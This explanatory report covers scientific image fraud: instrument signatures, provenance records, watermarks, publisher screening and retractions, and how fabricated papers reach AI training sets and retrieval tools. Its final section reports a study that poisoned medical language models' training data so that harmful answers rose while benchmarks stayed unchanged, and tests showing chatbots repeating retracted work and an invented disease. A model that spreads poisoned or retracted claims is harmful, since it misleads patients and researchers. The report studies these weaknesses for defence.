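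An uncropped image can still be fake or come from another experiment. A forger has to produce a whole membrane that matches the strip, the marker and the graph, which is harder than producing the strip alone. But nothing in the picture proves that a camera took it.

The instrument's original file usually contains more information than the published image. Many blot cameras record 65,536 levels of brightness, while an ordinary published image has 256. If someone converts a 256-level image to the camera's format, its pixels still take at most 256 different values, which a program can check by counting them. But a forger can add random noise to fill in the missing values.

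The file may also contain metadata, such as the date, the instrument's model and the exposure time. An investigator can compare these with the methods section and the laboratory's booking records. For example, a date before the mice in the experiment were born would be hard to explain unless the instrument's clock was set wrong.

Luo and colleagues want editorial staff to check metadata routinely and flag images that have lost it. Asking about missing metadata is reasonable, but its absence is weak evidence of fraud because exporting or screenshotting an image can remove it. STM's *From Image to Insight* reports that many integrity investigations find critical gaps in microscopy metadata. Intact metadata is not strong evidence of authenticity either, since anyone can edit unsigned metadata with ordinary software.

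### Signing at the instrument

A digital signature protects both the image and its metadata against later changes. As Jones describes the process, software on the instrument turns the file into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The instrument then signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that even the instrument's users can't read. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

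RSA, a common signature method, can illustrate this with very small numbers. Suppose the hash is 4, the private key is 7 and the public key is 3, and calculations with both keys use remainders after division by 33.

1. The instrument calculates 4⁷ = 16,384. The remainder after division by 33 is 16, which is the signature.
2. The editor receives the file and the signature and calculates 16³ = 4,096. The remainder after division by 33 is 4.
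3. The editor's software hashes the file again. If it gets 4, the file matches the signature. If somebody has edited the file and it now gives 5, the check fails.

A forger could easily work out the private key from numbers this small. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, which makes this infeasible with current methods.

Cytiva offers this kind of check for its ImageQuant 800 blot cameras and Typhoon laser scanners, with free software that checks whether a file has been changed. Jones calls the system a proof of concept because it works only with Cytiva's own machines. Other manufacturers could do the same, but a representative of a microscope company told Jones that there were still no standards after 10 or 15 years of community initiatives. The representative said companies want guidelines before they invest.

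A signature is only as reliable as the device that makes it. In August 2025, Nikon announced a signing function for the Z6III, a general-purpose camera. A user then showed that the camera could sign fraudulent images, and Nikon revoked all the certificates it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* concludes that conventional offline devices can't provide high-confidence records unless manufacturers add a secure area to the hardware.

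An attacker can feed fake data into the connection between a sensor and the chip that signs its data, and obtain a valid signature. To address this, Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues (2026, *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation*) built a prototype with the sensor and the signing unit on one chip. It measures voltages from heart muscle cells, but the researchers say the design could also work for cameras. The prototype is not secure, because its designers know the private keys and did not protect it against reverse engineering.

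Even a secure chip signs whatever reaches its sensor. Cardes and colleagues mention that someone could show the camera a fake picture on a screen, though they expect a good sensor to reveal this. A dishonest researcher could also load the wrong samples onto a gel and obtain a signed photograph of a real but mislabelled blot. That takes as much laboratory work as an honest blot, so a signing requirement would still make it much harder for paper mills to produce figures in bulk.

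It could also exclude honest researchers. Jones expects many instruments without this function to remain in use for years, especially at poorer institutions, and some laboratories build their own.

### Provenance records that follow a file

Researchers crop and adjust most images before publication. Any change gives the file a new hash, so the instrument's signature no longer matches it. The simplest solution is to submit the signed original with the published version. Another is to keep a provenance record that also covers the editing.

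The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology, camera and media companies. A C2PA record, called a Content Credential, can list the device or program that made a file, the date and every later edit, with a signature for each step. The Office of Research Integrity's *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance* explains how researchers can turn these records on in Adobe Photoshop. A record can show that somebody changed the contrast, but not whether the change was scientifically justified.

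*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes VerITAS, a system that produces a mathematical proof that an image comes from a signed original with only permitted changes, such as cropping or resizing. An editor could use the proof to verify that a cropped strip came from the signed blot. But the proof would not show whether the author had cropped out an inconvenient band, so the editor would still need to see the full membrane.

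Forging a signed record without the key is computationally infeasible, according to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), but removing one is easy. The Scholarly Kitchen (2025), a blog about academic publishing, recommended Content Credentials in a post and attached one to the post's picture, but the blog's own software stripped it out. According to the same post, Adobe sold AI-generated pictures of attacks in Gaza and Israel with records that identified them as generated, but nobody thought to check them.

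C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes a programme that tests products and publishes a list of those that meet its security requirements. This should make records more reliable, but journals must also preserve and read them. In March 2025 STM was exploring a pilot project for academic publishing. It discontinued its image-integrity working group a year later, according to STM's *Image Integrity Working Group*. But Joris van Rossum of STM was still calling for technical safeguards, including image watermarks, at a meeting in Beijing in June 2026.

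### Watermarks from generators

An instrument's signature is evidence that an image is real. Some generators add a watermark, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID, which is evidence that a model made or edited the image. SynthID hides a pattern in the pixels that software can recognise. The Office of Research Integrity says this pattern survives most cropping, resizing, heavy JPEG compression and screenshots, which would remove a C2PA record.

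In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that it was adding SynthID to its images alongside C2PA records. A public tool checks for both in images from OpenAI. Since July, organisations have also been able to build the check into their own systems, so a journal could run it on every submitted figure.

A watermark in a supposedly untouched blot would be much stronger evidence than an ordinary detector's score, because the generator's maker deliberately added it. It would still not prove fraud. If an author asked ChatGPT to tidy the labels on a real blot, the returned image could carry a watermark even if the bands were accurate. Microsoft also warns that attacks can make authentic content appear synthetic. In either case, comparing the image with the original file could settle whether the data had changed.

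The absence of a watermark proves very little, because a forger can use a model that doesn't add one, such as a publicly available model run on their own computer. When OpenAI's tool finds no signal, its result is therefore inconclusive.

### If the raw data are fake too

A forger who can generate a figure may also be able to generate the raw data behind it. In 2022, Gu and colleagues advised journals to request high-resolution files, but these are now much easier to fake. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* assumes that a dishonest submitter has a pool of generated X-rays and sends only those likely to pass the receiver's checks. The receiver therefore separately records whether each image's origin is known, and an unknown origin stays recorded as unknown even if the image passes the pixel checks.

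This objection is strongest against unsigned files that authors produce only after an editor asks. Even then, a request for raw data has some value, because a forger must make the uncropped blots, repeat experiments and measurements agree with each other, and each additional file is another chance to make a mistake. In *Beijing Roundtable Addresses Research Integrity's Role in Advancing Open Science* (Lai, Wu and Sun, 2026), You Wu argues that honest authors have no reason to refuse to share original files and that dishonest ones would struggle to produce them. The first claim is too strong, since honest authors lose files and may have to protect patients' privacy. Dishonest authors will also struggle less as models get better at producing consistent sets of files.

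Depositing files when the instrument records them makes it harder to invent data later. As a fallback for older instruments, Jones suggests image repositories that certify files on upload. The certificate would prove that the file existed on the upload date, but not that an instrument made it. A forger could still upload a generated file, but would have to do so before knowing what reviewers would ask, and could not replace it unnoticed afterwards.

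Combining deposit with signing provides stronger evidence. Before a recording, the prototype made by Cardes and colleagues receives a recent code that nobody could have known much earlier from a public database. The chip includes this code in the hash that it signs, and software then uploads the signature to the same database. This shows that the recording was made after the code became available and before the signature was uploaded. In a test on 6 August 2021, the team dated two recordings of about ten seconds each to between 14:34 and 14:40.

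The chip also includes each recording's hash in the next one:

hashₙ = SHA256(dataₙ, hashₙ₋₁, flagₙ)

SHA256 is the hash function, and the flag shows whether somebody has reset the device. If a researcher deletes the third of five recordings, the fourth does not follow from the second, so anyone who checks the chain can see the gap.

A complete chain of signed recordings could expose selective publication of results, a problem that has nothing to do with AI. A senior researcher told Jones that a published blot may be a very atypical example that took three months to obtain. The chain would reveal that other attempts existed, though readers would need the files to see their results.

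No signature or deposit can prove that the tube marked "treated" contained treated cells. Replication tests the scientific claim directly, since another laboratory prepares its own samples. If several careful laboratories can't reproduce a large effect, readers have good reason to doubt it, even if the original image is authentic. A single failure is weaker evidence, because cells and antibodies vary between laboratories. A successful replication supports the claim but doesn't clear the original authors, who may have faked an image of a real effect.

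Replication is also far too slow and expensive for a journal to require for every submission. Hylke Koers of STM and Katie Peace of the publisher Taylor & Francis argued at the Beijing meeting that research assessments should give scientists credit for replication work.

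## How publishers and institutions respond

Journals can't repeat the experiments they publish, so they try to keep out false figures by screening images and questioning authors about suspicious ones. When a false figure gets through, the journal has to decide how to warn readers, often with help from the author's university.

### From submission to acceptance

The publishers' association STM interviewed 18 experts at 13 publishing organisations for its report *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026). According to the report, publishers check manuscripts at submission, during peer review and just before acceptance. At submission, software screens email addresses, references, text and images. Staff decide whether anything it flags is a real problem, so a flag alone does not get a paper rejected. Some large publishers have more than 100 people working on research integrity.

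The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has described in unusual detail what happens to a suspect figure. Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues (2025), in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, report on a year in which the society used Imagetwin on accepted manuscripts at all 15 of its journals. A duplicated image went through these steps:

1. Imagetwin compared the manuscript's images with each other and with published ones.
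2. An image specialist looked at each match and then laid the two images over each other in Photoshop, which subtracted their colour values. Identical pixels give zero, so a true copy appears completely black.
3. If the match held up, the society's ethics staff asked the authors to explain it and, where necessary, to send the original data. The manuscript waited in the meantime.
4. Authors with a satisfactory answer replaced the image or declared the reuse in the legend.
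5. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the ethics staff consulted the journal's editors, who could ask for a new experiment or revoke the acceptance.

A case averaged about 14 emails, and took as many as 42 if the authors had to repeat an experiment or the decision changed. Staff spent an average of 1.5 hours on a problem found before publication and up to 10 hours on one found afterwards. The society has since moved the check to the revision stage, so editors can reject a paper instead of withdrawing an acceptance.

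A figure made entirely by AI would probably pass the first two steps, and Chaturvedi and colleagues say that tools for detecting AI-generated images are not yet consistently reliable.

### What screening has caught

The ASM pilot ran from March 2023 to March 2024 and had these results:

| | Manuscripts | Share of those screened |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 2,627 | 100% |
| With an image problem | 410 | 15.6% |
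| – duplication | 248 | 9.4% |
| – undeclared splicing | 125 | 4.8% |
| – uneven enhancement | 37 | 1.4% |
| Referred to editors | 12 | 0.46% |
| Acceptance revoked | 6 | 0.23% |

Most duplications were innocent. Authors had forgotten to replace a placeholder image, for example, or had reused a control without saying so. In three of the 12 cases that went to the editors, the authors had to repeat the experiment, and in another three they could substitute data from a replicate.

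Chaturvedi and colleagues report a duplication rate of 3.9% and conclude that it has not risen since Bik's 2016 survey, which found 3.8%. But they divided the 248 duplications by all 6,416 accepted manuscripts, including those without images that Imagetwin could check. Bik's survey covered only papers that mentioned Western blots, so the 9.4% rate among manuscripts with checkable images is the closer comparison. That rate doesn't prove an increase, because the society also counted images copied from other papers, which Bik's survey did not look for.

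Jana Christopher, the image analyst who described the repeated blot backgrounds in 2018, has seen higher rates elsewhere. In *Jana Christopher*, an interview with the UK Research Integrity Office, she says that journals flagged 20% to 35% of the manuscripts checked at acceptance and eventually rescinded acceptance for 1% to 8%. The rates vary by journal and field, partly because blots are easier to manipulate than, say, images of protein structures.

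Other publishers have released less information. The journal *Science* and its sister journals adopted Proofig after a trial. Their editors first look for a harmless explanation, such as a panel that enlarges part of another, and then ask the authors. According to *All Science journals will now do an AI-powered check for image fraud*, a news report that Proofig reposted, most authors in the trial had an explanation and corrected their figures. Editor-in-chief Holden Thorp wrote that "papers that should not be published were detected", but *Science* did not say how many.

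Springer Nature built its own program, SnappShot. The first version, from December 2023, checked only for duplicated gels and blots within one article. Welschot (2024), in *AI in Research Integrity*, reports that testers had used it to retract or withdraw "dozens" of articles. A rate can't be calculated without the number of articles they checked.

Wiley added Imagetwin to its submission platform in 2026. In a pilot, the program found more than three times as many image problems as human reviewers alone, according to Research Information's *Wiley adds AI image fraud detection to Research Exchange*. This is the company's own count, and a problem can be anything from a mislabelled control to an invented blot. In November, Proofig became available inside ScholarOne, a submission system used by many publishers' journals (Hansen, 2026, *Proofig AI Joins the Silverchair Universe*). Both programs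 also look for AI-generated images, but the detailed results so far concern duplication and conventional editing, so they are weak evidence of how many generated images journals stop.

### Shared screening and rising submissions

A paper mill can send the same manuscript to several publishers, each of which sees only its own copy. The STM Integrity Hub, launched in 2022, lets publishers look together for patterns like this. It screened more than 20,000 submissions a month in May 2024, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024). STM (2025) reported that by September 2025 the Hub was screening 125,000 a month for more than 35 publishers, using 15 tools, and intercepting about 1,000 suspected paper-mill submissions a month. Each publisher still decides for itself what to do with a flagged manuscript, partly because of competition law.

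Those 1,000 manuscripts are 0.8% of the total, well below the 2% of submissions that publishers consider likely fakes. The Hub may be missing many fakes, or its members may receive fewer than average. Knowledgespeak describes the numbers as estimates by the participating publishers, and they cover every kind of warning sign, including suspicious text and references. A paper mill can also send a manuscript that fails the Hub's checks to a publisher outside the Hub. STM acknowledges that its shared projects reach only a limited proportion of the world's thousands of publishers.

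Publishers also have more papers to screen. Springer Nature received 2.3 million submissions in 2024 and 3.1 million in 2025, according to its page *Research Integrity*. In October 2026 arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. It called the cap a stopgap in response to AI, but submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month. Few arXiv papers contain blots or tissue sections, but arXiv's moderators have the same problem as journal staff, because AI has sped up writing papers more than checking them.

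### Rules on AI images

The major publishers prohibit authors from presenting generated images as data. *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (August 2026) lists "fabricating data, citations or results" and "creating photorealistic images (deepfakes)" among the prohibited uses of AI. The ban on fabricating data covers generated blots, which may not count as photorealistic.

The rules differ more on illustrations. Springer Nature's *AI guidance for our researchers and communities* says AI images are "not permitted for publication unless they meet specific exceptions". It allows images that are legally sourced, directly about AI or based on verifiable scientific data, and authors must label them "AI-generated". The exception for images based on data could cause disputes, because an image model can draw real data inaccurately.

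Elsevier's journals instead allow some AI-made illustrations, under a policy that *Updated generative AI policies for journals* explained in August 2026. For Elsevier's books, *Generative AI Policies for Books and Commissioned Content* does not allow authors to use AI "to create or alter images in submitted manuscripts", so an AI-drawn diagram allowed in a journal could break the rules for a book. Frontiers also allowed generated illustrations at the time of the rat figure.

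These differences make it easier for honest authors to break a rule by accident, as the doctors with the tape measure said they had. They matter little to forgers, who break every publisher's rules anyway and won't disclose anything.

Few authors disclose their use of AI. *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act* (Blake, 2026) cites an analysis of 75,172 papers published since 2023, of which only about 0.1% explicitly disclosed it. Most of the undisclosed use probably involved text. Blake also reports that in August 2025 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose guidance most publishers follow, made undisclosed use of AI grounds for retraction. An editor who finds a generator's watermark in a supposed micrograph could therefore act on the failure to disclose, without first proving that the experiment never took place. But because disclosure is so rare, editors also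 need to separate undisclosed language editing from undisclosed changes to data, or they would have grounds to retract many sound papers.

### Corrections, warnings and retractions

After publication, anyone can raise a concern, by writing to the journal or posting on PubPeer. Some publishers receive automatic alerts when somebody comments on one of their papers. At Springer Nature, the research integrity team investigates and contacts the authors, and sometimes their institution or outside experts. The journal's editor makes the final decision. The main notices are these:

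| Notice | When Springer Nature uses it |
|---|---|
| Editor's note | The journal has begun an inquiry. Databases do not index the note. |
| Expression of concern | The editors have serious concerns about the paper. Databases index it, and it may be temporary or final. |
| Correction | An important error does not undermine the conclusions. |
| Retraction | Problems substantially undermine the paper's integrity, or the research broke ethical rules. |

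A clear case of plagiarism may take weeks to resolve, while a disputed case with many authors or a university investigation can take years. "There is no standard timeline," one publisher told STM's interviewers. Some delays are unrelated to the difficulty of the case. Retraction Watch's *Anatomy of a retraction* (2025) describes a paper whose authors' institution had found spliced and duplicated images and recommended retraction. The retraction took six years, and the journal's office blamed "internal miscommunication".

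In other cases, the original data are no longer available. Retraction Watch (2025) reports on a University of Dundee paper in which images appeared more than once. More than 20 years after the work, neither the corresponding author nor the university could obtain the data, so they decided retraction was the best course. The authors maintained that the main conclusions were still valid.

The study of brain haemorrhage papers gives the best measure of how often journals act on reports of image problems. Aquarius and colleagues reported the problems to the journals or publishers and followed the papers until the end of July 2025. By then, journals had corrected 55 of the 243 problematic papers, retracted 19 and issued expressions of concern for seven. One publisher had marked another five as under investigation. The remaining 157, or 65%, had no notice. The team had posted its first comments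 two years earlier, though some reports were much more recent.

In nine of the 55 corrected papers, Aquarius's team found new problems or old ones that the correction had missed. One journal at first replaced an image without publishing a notice. Authors usually correct a duplication by supplying another picture, and a dishonest author can now generate one. Journals therefore need to ask for the raw data behind both the original image and its replacement.

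### The Hindawi retractions

The largest clean-up so far was at Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley had bought. By early 2024 it had retracted about 9,600 articles, according to a report that Aquarius and colleagues cite. These made up much of the recent rise in retractions. Journals across all publishers retracted nearly 14,000 papers in 2023, up from about 2,000 a decade earlier, according to Gerhard's *Detecting Research Misconduct in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

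Wiley said paper-mill activity at Hindawi cost it about $18 million in revenue in one quarter, and it eventually dropped the Hindawi name, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Future of Image Integrity in Scientific Research* (2024). The articles were retracted for paper-mill activity in general, so the retractions don't show how many had fake images.

An image problem can take the microbiology society 10 hours to handle after publication. At that rate, 9,600 articles would take 96,000 hours, or more than 50 years for one full-time employee. A publisher with a batch of suspect papers therefore has a strong reason to look for evidence that applies to all of them, such as manipulated peer review. However, an honest paper in the same special issue may be retracted along with the rest.

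### Universities and governments

Universities can seize laboratory records and question the people who made them, while journals can only ask for the records. Since January 2026, US institutions have had to follow the revised federal regulation on research misconduct. It gives them 90 days for an inquiry, which determines whether an allegation deserves a full investigation, and 180 days for the investigation itself, up from 60 and 120. A journal that waits for the outcome may therefore wait nine months, or longer if the university obtains an extension.

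The regulation generally covers only misconduct from the six years before the allegation, unless the researcher has since reused or cited the disputed material. It also provides that journals and publishers may need to know who is under investigation before the case ends. This should help editors who would otherwise learn of a problem only from the final report.

Some institutions try to find problems before submission. The US hospital system Mass General Brigham offers Imagetwin to its own researchers but warns them in its guide, *What is Imagetwin?*, not to rely on it too heavily. Wider access to such programs helps careful authors catch mislabelled files, but it also lets dishonest authors check whether a figure will pass screening.

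About 8,200 of the 9,600 retracted Hindawi articles (85%) had at least one co-author with a Chinese affiliation. In 2020, China banned cash rewards for publishing papers. In early 2024, it conducted its first nationwide review of retractions and misconduct, which required universities to report and investigate their retracted papers. Central South University imposed severe penalties in the case of the 12-division rulers, but announced them only after the case had become national news.

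Penalties do little to change the reasons people buy papers. In the survey of medical residents in southwest China, published in 2024, 53.7% admitted at least one form of misconduct, though some of that misconduct may predate the ban on cash rewards. Aquarius and colleagues suggest that a national programme to raise universities' rankings keeps up the pressure to publish, but several Chinese scholars dispute that the programme has such far-reaching effects.

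### Do publishers correct too little and too slowly?

Many open-access journals charge authors a fee for each published article, so they earn more by accepting more papers. Critics argue that this makes publishers careless about what they accept and slow to retract it. Hindawi's journals accepted thousands of bad papers, which supports the critics, but the consequences were expensive for its owner, Wiley, which suggests that publishers also have a financial reason to be careful. However, a publisher receives the fees immediately and loses money only if somebody discovers the bad papers.

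Springer Nature responded to an open letter criticising *Scientific Reports* by saying it had added almost 200 full-time employees to its pre-checks and research integrity team and was committed to investigating every issue raised (quoted in For Better Science, 2026). The investment is substantial, but the number of employees doesn't measure how many bad papers they stop. *Scientific Reports* published the nonsensical autism figure in November 2025.

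Retraction totals are also inconclusive. Springer Nature retracted 2,923 articles in 2024 and 1,462 in 2025, while its yearly output grew from about 482,000 articles to 539,000. The fall in retractions could mean that it had fewer bad papers left to retract, or that it was dealing with them more slowly. More than half of the articles retracted in 2025 came out before 2024.

Publishers also say that they must be fair to authors and that legal and privacy rules limit what they can disclose. STM points out that public accusations can damage the reputations of people whom an investigation later clears. This is a good reason to be cautious about blaming an author, but a weaker one for leaving readers without a warning, because an expression of concern can describe the problem without deciding who caused it. Aquarius's team cleared only seven of its 250 suspicious papers, so if journals had immediately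 put a temporary notice on all of them, about 3% of the notices would have been unwarranted. The share would be higher for accusers who check less carefully, so editors would still need to look at the images before posting a notice.

Publishers' best reply is that outsiders never see the fake papers that journals stop before publication. If one journal receives 100 fakes and stops 90, while another receives 10 and stops none, each publishes 10. A sleuth who reads only published papers can't tell which journal screens well. Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026) describes intercepting paper mill submissions as this kind of hidden work.

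But outsiders can't verify publishers' screening while it stays hidden. Springer Nature's figures of 3.1 million submissions and 539,000 published articles don't help much, because most rejections are for ordinary reasons such as scope or quality. The microbiology society published how many manuscripts it screened, how many had problems and what happened to them. If the large publishers did the same, with a separate count for suspected generated images, readers could judge their screening by its results.

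## What fabricated papers do to AI models trained on the literature

Developers train language models on scientific papers, some of which are fake. A model can learn a false result from these papers during training, or a search tool can give it a fake paper when a user asks a question.

### From the journal to the training set

Suppose a paper uses a fabricated blot to claim that a drug lowers the amount of a protein. An open-access archive such as PubMed Central stores a copy, and a developer extracts the text to train a language model. The extraction removes the blot but keeps the sentences describing it. The model learns to predict each word in its training text from the words before it, and may come to link the drug with the protein and repeat the claim to a user.

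If the journal later retracts the paper, it marks the paper on its website and publishes a separate notice. Neither step changes the copy in the training corpus, and the developer may not have collected the notice.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) measured how many retracted papers appear in peS2o, the scientific part of a public training corpus. Of 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022, about 12,229 (roughly one in three) were in peS2o. Among health and biology papers, the share was 48%. For 115 of the 145 papers Gracia examined more closely (79%), nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. Duplicated or manipulated images were among the reasons for retraction in 17% of cases, which corresponds to about 2,000 papers.

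Language models often fail to identify retracted papers, even when the retractions were widely publicised. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models, without web search, on the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. The models labelled 82% to 88% of them as not retracted, often because the abstract didn't mention a retraction. They wrongly labelled only about 0.1% of other papers as retracted, so their correct identifications were not just lucky guesses, but their explanations for those retractions were often wrong.

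Thelwall's team had earlier asked ChatGPT 30 times to evaluate each of 217 papers that journals had retracted or readers had questioned. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*.

A false claim in a corpus doesn't necessarily change a model's answers. Gracia compared a base model with a version trained further on uncorrected EU laws. The further-trained version was no more likely to prefer the erroneous wording (53.0% of cases, against 54.6% for the base model). The errors were mostly small ones in legal texts, so the result may not apply to a medical claim that several papers repeat.

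### Planted and accidental errors

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues measured the effect of false text directly by planting it in training data. The misinformation made up only 0.001% of the data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them still rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the damage.

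Fabricated papers probably make up much more than 0.001% of the biomedical literature, and models get much of their medical knowledge from that literature. According to the study's supplement, most of the medical concepts in The Pile, a public training set, come from PubMed Central and PubMed abstracts. But the 4.8% can't be applied to fabricated papers, because the team targeted particular medical topics, while paper mills spread their false claims over many genes, drugs and diseases.

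The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds like a laboratory method but means nothing, shows how a model can pick up an accidental error. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to articles from the 1950s, where a scanning program had joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase reappeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. By April 2025 it was in 22 papers.

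The team gave several models snippets of the old articles to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Snoswell and colleagues think the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

This is good evidence that a model can learn an error from very few documents and that later models can inherit it. It is weaker evidence that the models treat the phrase as a real method, because the prompts came from the scanned articles and the models may have just memorised a faulty scan.

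### When a model looks up the paper

Many chatbots and research tools use retrieval, which means they search the web or a database for relevant papers and the model writes its answer from what they find. Retrieval can alert the model to a retraction that happened after its training, but only if the notice arrives with the text. The notice may be missing because the database is outdated or because the tool passes on an abstract without its retraction mark. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, points out that users can also upload PDFs of retracted papers. A PDF saved before the retraction carries no warning.

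Hammer (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, reports a test of nine free tools on 15 retracted papers. For each paper, the team asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and then whether and why the journal had retracted it. The table shows for how many of the 15 papers each tool answered everything correctly, and for how many it included the retracted paper in the overview or list of articles without a warning:

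| Tool | All five answers correct | Retracted paper included without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools are made for research, and Hammer suggests they did badly because several rely on databases that are not regularly updated. The scoring was strict, since one wrong answer in five was enough to fail, and calling a paper "controversial" counted as wrong. The second column is less affected by the strict scoring and shows more directly what would happen to someone reading up on a topic.

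According to beSpacific, *MIT Technology Review* ran a similar test with questions based on 21 retracted papers. Elicit referred to five of the papers, Perplexity to 11 and Ai2 ScholarQA to 17. Both tests took place in 2025, so current versions of the tools may do better.

### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether chatbots would repeat it. In early 2024 they described it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review). Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the lead author's name meant "lying loser" and that at least one preprint stated it was made up. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed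 it to blue light.

The chatbots repeated the claim so soon that they had probably found it by searching the web, although the experiment did not separate retrieval from training. The experiment also did not include a real but obscure disease for comparison, so it can't show how often chatbots accept fabricated claims in general. But it does show that a chatbot may use a paper despite an explicit statement that the paper is made up.

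Researchers also repeated the claim. In November 2024, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes, called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition. The journal retracted the study 16 months later. In the notice, *Retraction* (2026), the editor said that the study contained three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease. The authors disagreed with the decision. A model could still have learned about the disease from this paper even if its developer had removed the fake preprints from the training corpus.

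AI systems that do research automatically could speed up this cycle. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, argues that such systems may favour published positive results when they search the literature, when they write up their findings and when they score them. If these stages increased the bias by factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, the combined factor would be about 2.18. Chauhan chose the factors with the help of related studies and did not measure them in a working system, so the calculation only illustrates how small biases multiply. Fabricated papers would probably add to this bias, since a paper mill has little reason to invent a failed experiment.

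### What this implies for images

The studies above tested text, so they don't show what a fabricated figure does to a model that learns from images. Developers can train such a model on figures paired with their captions, extracted from the same open-access papers. The likely effects depend on how the figure is false.

A model trained on a well-made fake blot may still learn to read blots correctly. If the caption says that drug-treated cells contain less protein and their band is faint, the image matches the caption, even though nobody ran the experiment. The claim about the drug is false, and the model could also learn it from the text.

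Image reuse could do more damage to the model's ability to interpret images. If the same micrograph is labeled "treated" in one paper and "untreated" in another, the model is trained on contradictory descriptions of the same cells. A generated kidney section with impossible anatomy could also teach it the wrong structure for a normal kidney. The size of these effects would depend on how many such figures the training set contains relative to correct ones.

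### Detectors and their "authentic" examples

False figures cause a more direct problem for detectors, because developers need authentic images as examples and often take them from published papers. This is circular, since the detector is supposed to identify which published images are authentic.

Hu and colleagues took their "real" figures from open-access papers selected by licence. A licence permits reuse of a figure but doesn't show that the experiment took place. For *THEMIS* (2026), a test of how well AI models recognise fraud in papers, several annotators also inspected the source papers for integrity. Inspection can remove obvious problems, but experts often miss good fakes. Studies of fraudulent text have a similar weakness. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) compared 800 fraudulent papers with 800 "genuine" ones, meaning papers that were not in its list of retractions.

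Shao and colleagues developed GAN-Blot with 4,939 blots from 84 papers that journals had retracted or readers had questioned. The papers date from 2001 to 2019, so the team's label, "non-AI-generated", is probably right for nearly all the blots. But some may be spliced or retouched, and the team also tested detectors on blots of this kind. If a detector flagged a blot for signs of tampering, the team counted that as a false alarm.

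Unrecognised generated images in a reference set can make a worse detector look better. Suppose a set of 1,000 "authentic" images contains 20 generated ones that nobody has noticed. Detectors A and B each wrongly flag about 10 of the 980 authentic images. A also flags 18 of the 20 generated images, while B flags none. The developer would count about 28 false alarms for A and 10 for B, and might choose B.

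### Using only older images

One remedy is to take authentic examples only from papers published before modern image generators existed, as Gosselin did. A cut-off before November 2020, when researchers posted an early demonstration of GAN-made blots, should exclude almost all generated images.

It would not exclude older kinds of fraud, such as some of the duplications in Bik's survey. This flaw is tolerable for a detector that only has to recognise generated images, because duplicated photographs are not generated.

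Differences between old and new images are a bigger problem. If all the authentic examples are old and all the fakes are new, a detector may learn to recognise old cameras and compression instead of authenticity. It could then flag authentic images from new instruments as fake.

New images straight from a laboratory avoid both problems, if the laboratory can be trusted. Shao's team obtained its cropped laboratory blots and 195 full-size photographs this way in 2025. Even with these images, detection results differed depending on how the images were prepared. The detector RINE flagged none of the cropped blots but 10% of the full-size photographs, while UniFD flagged 7% of the blots and 28% of the photographs. A reference set therefore needs images from many laboratories, prepared in the ways authors prepare them.

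### Filters, labels and raw data

Developers can start to keep false claims out of language models by removing retracted papers from the training data. This is easy because public databases list retractions. OpenAlex, a free index of research papers, marked 392 of the 397 retracted papers that Gracia looked up as retracted.

But most fraudulent papers are never retracted. Journals had retracted fewer than a third of the suspected paper-mill articles that Richardson's team could trace, so removing every retracted paper from the corpus would still leave most of them in. When Retraction Watch published *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, nearly two dozen papers contained "vegetative electron microscopy" or a close variant, and only one had been retracted.

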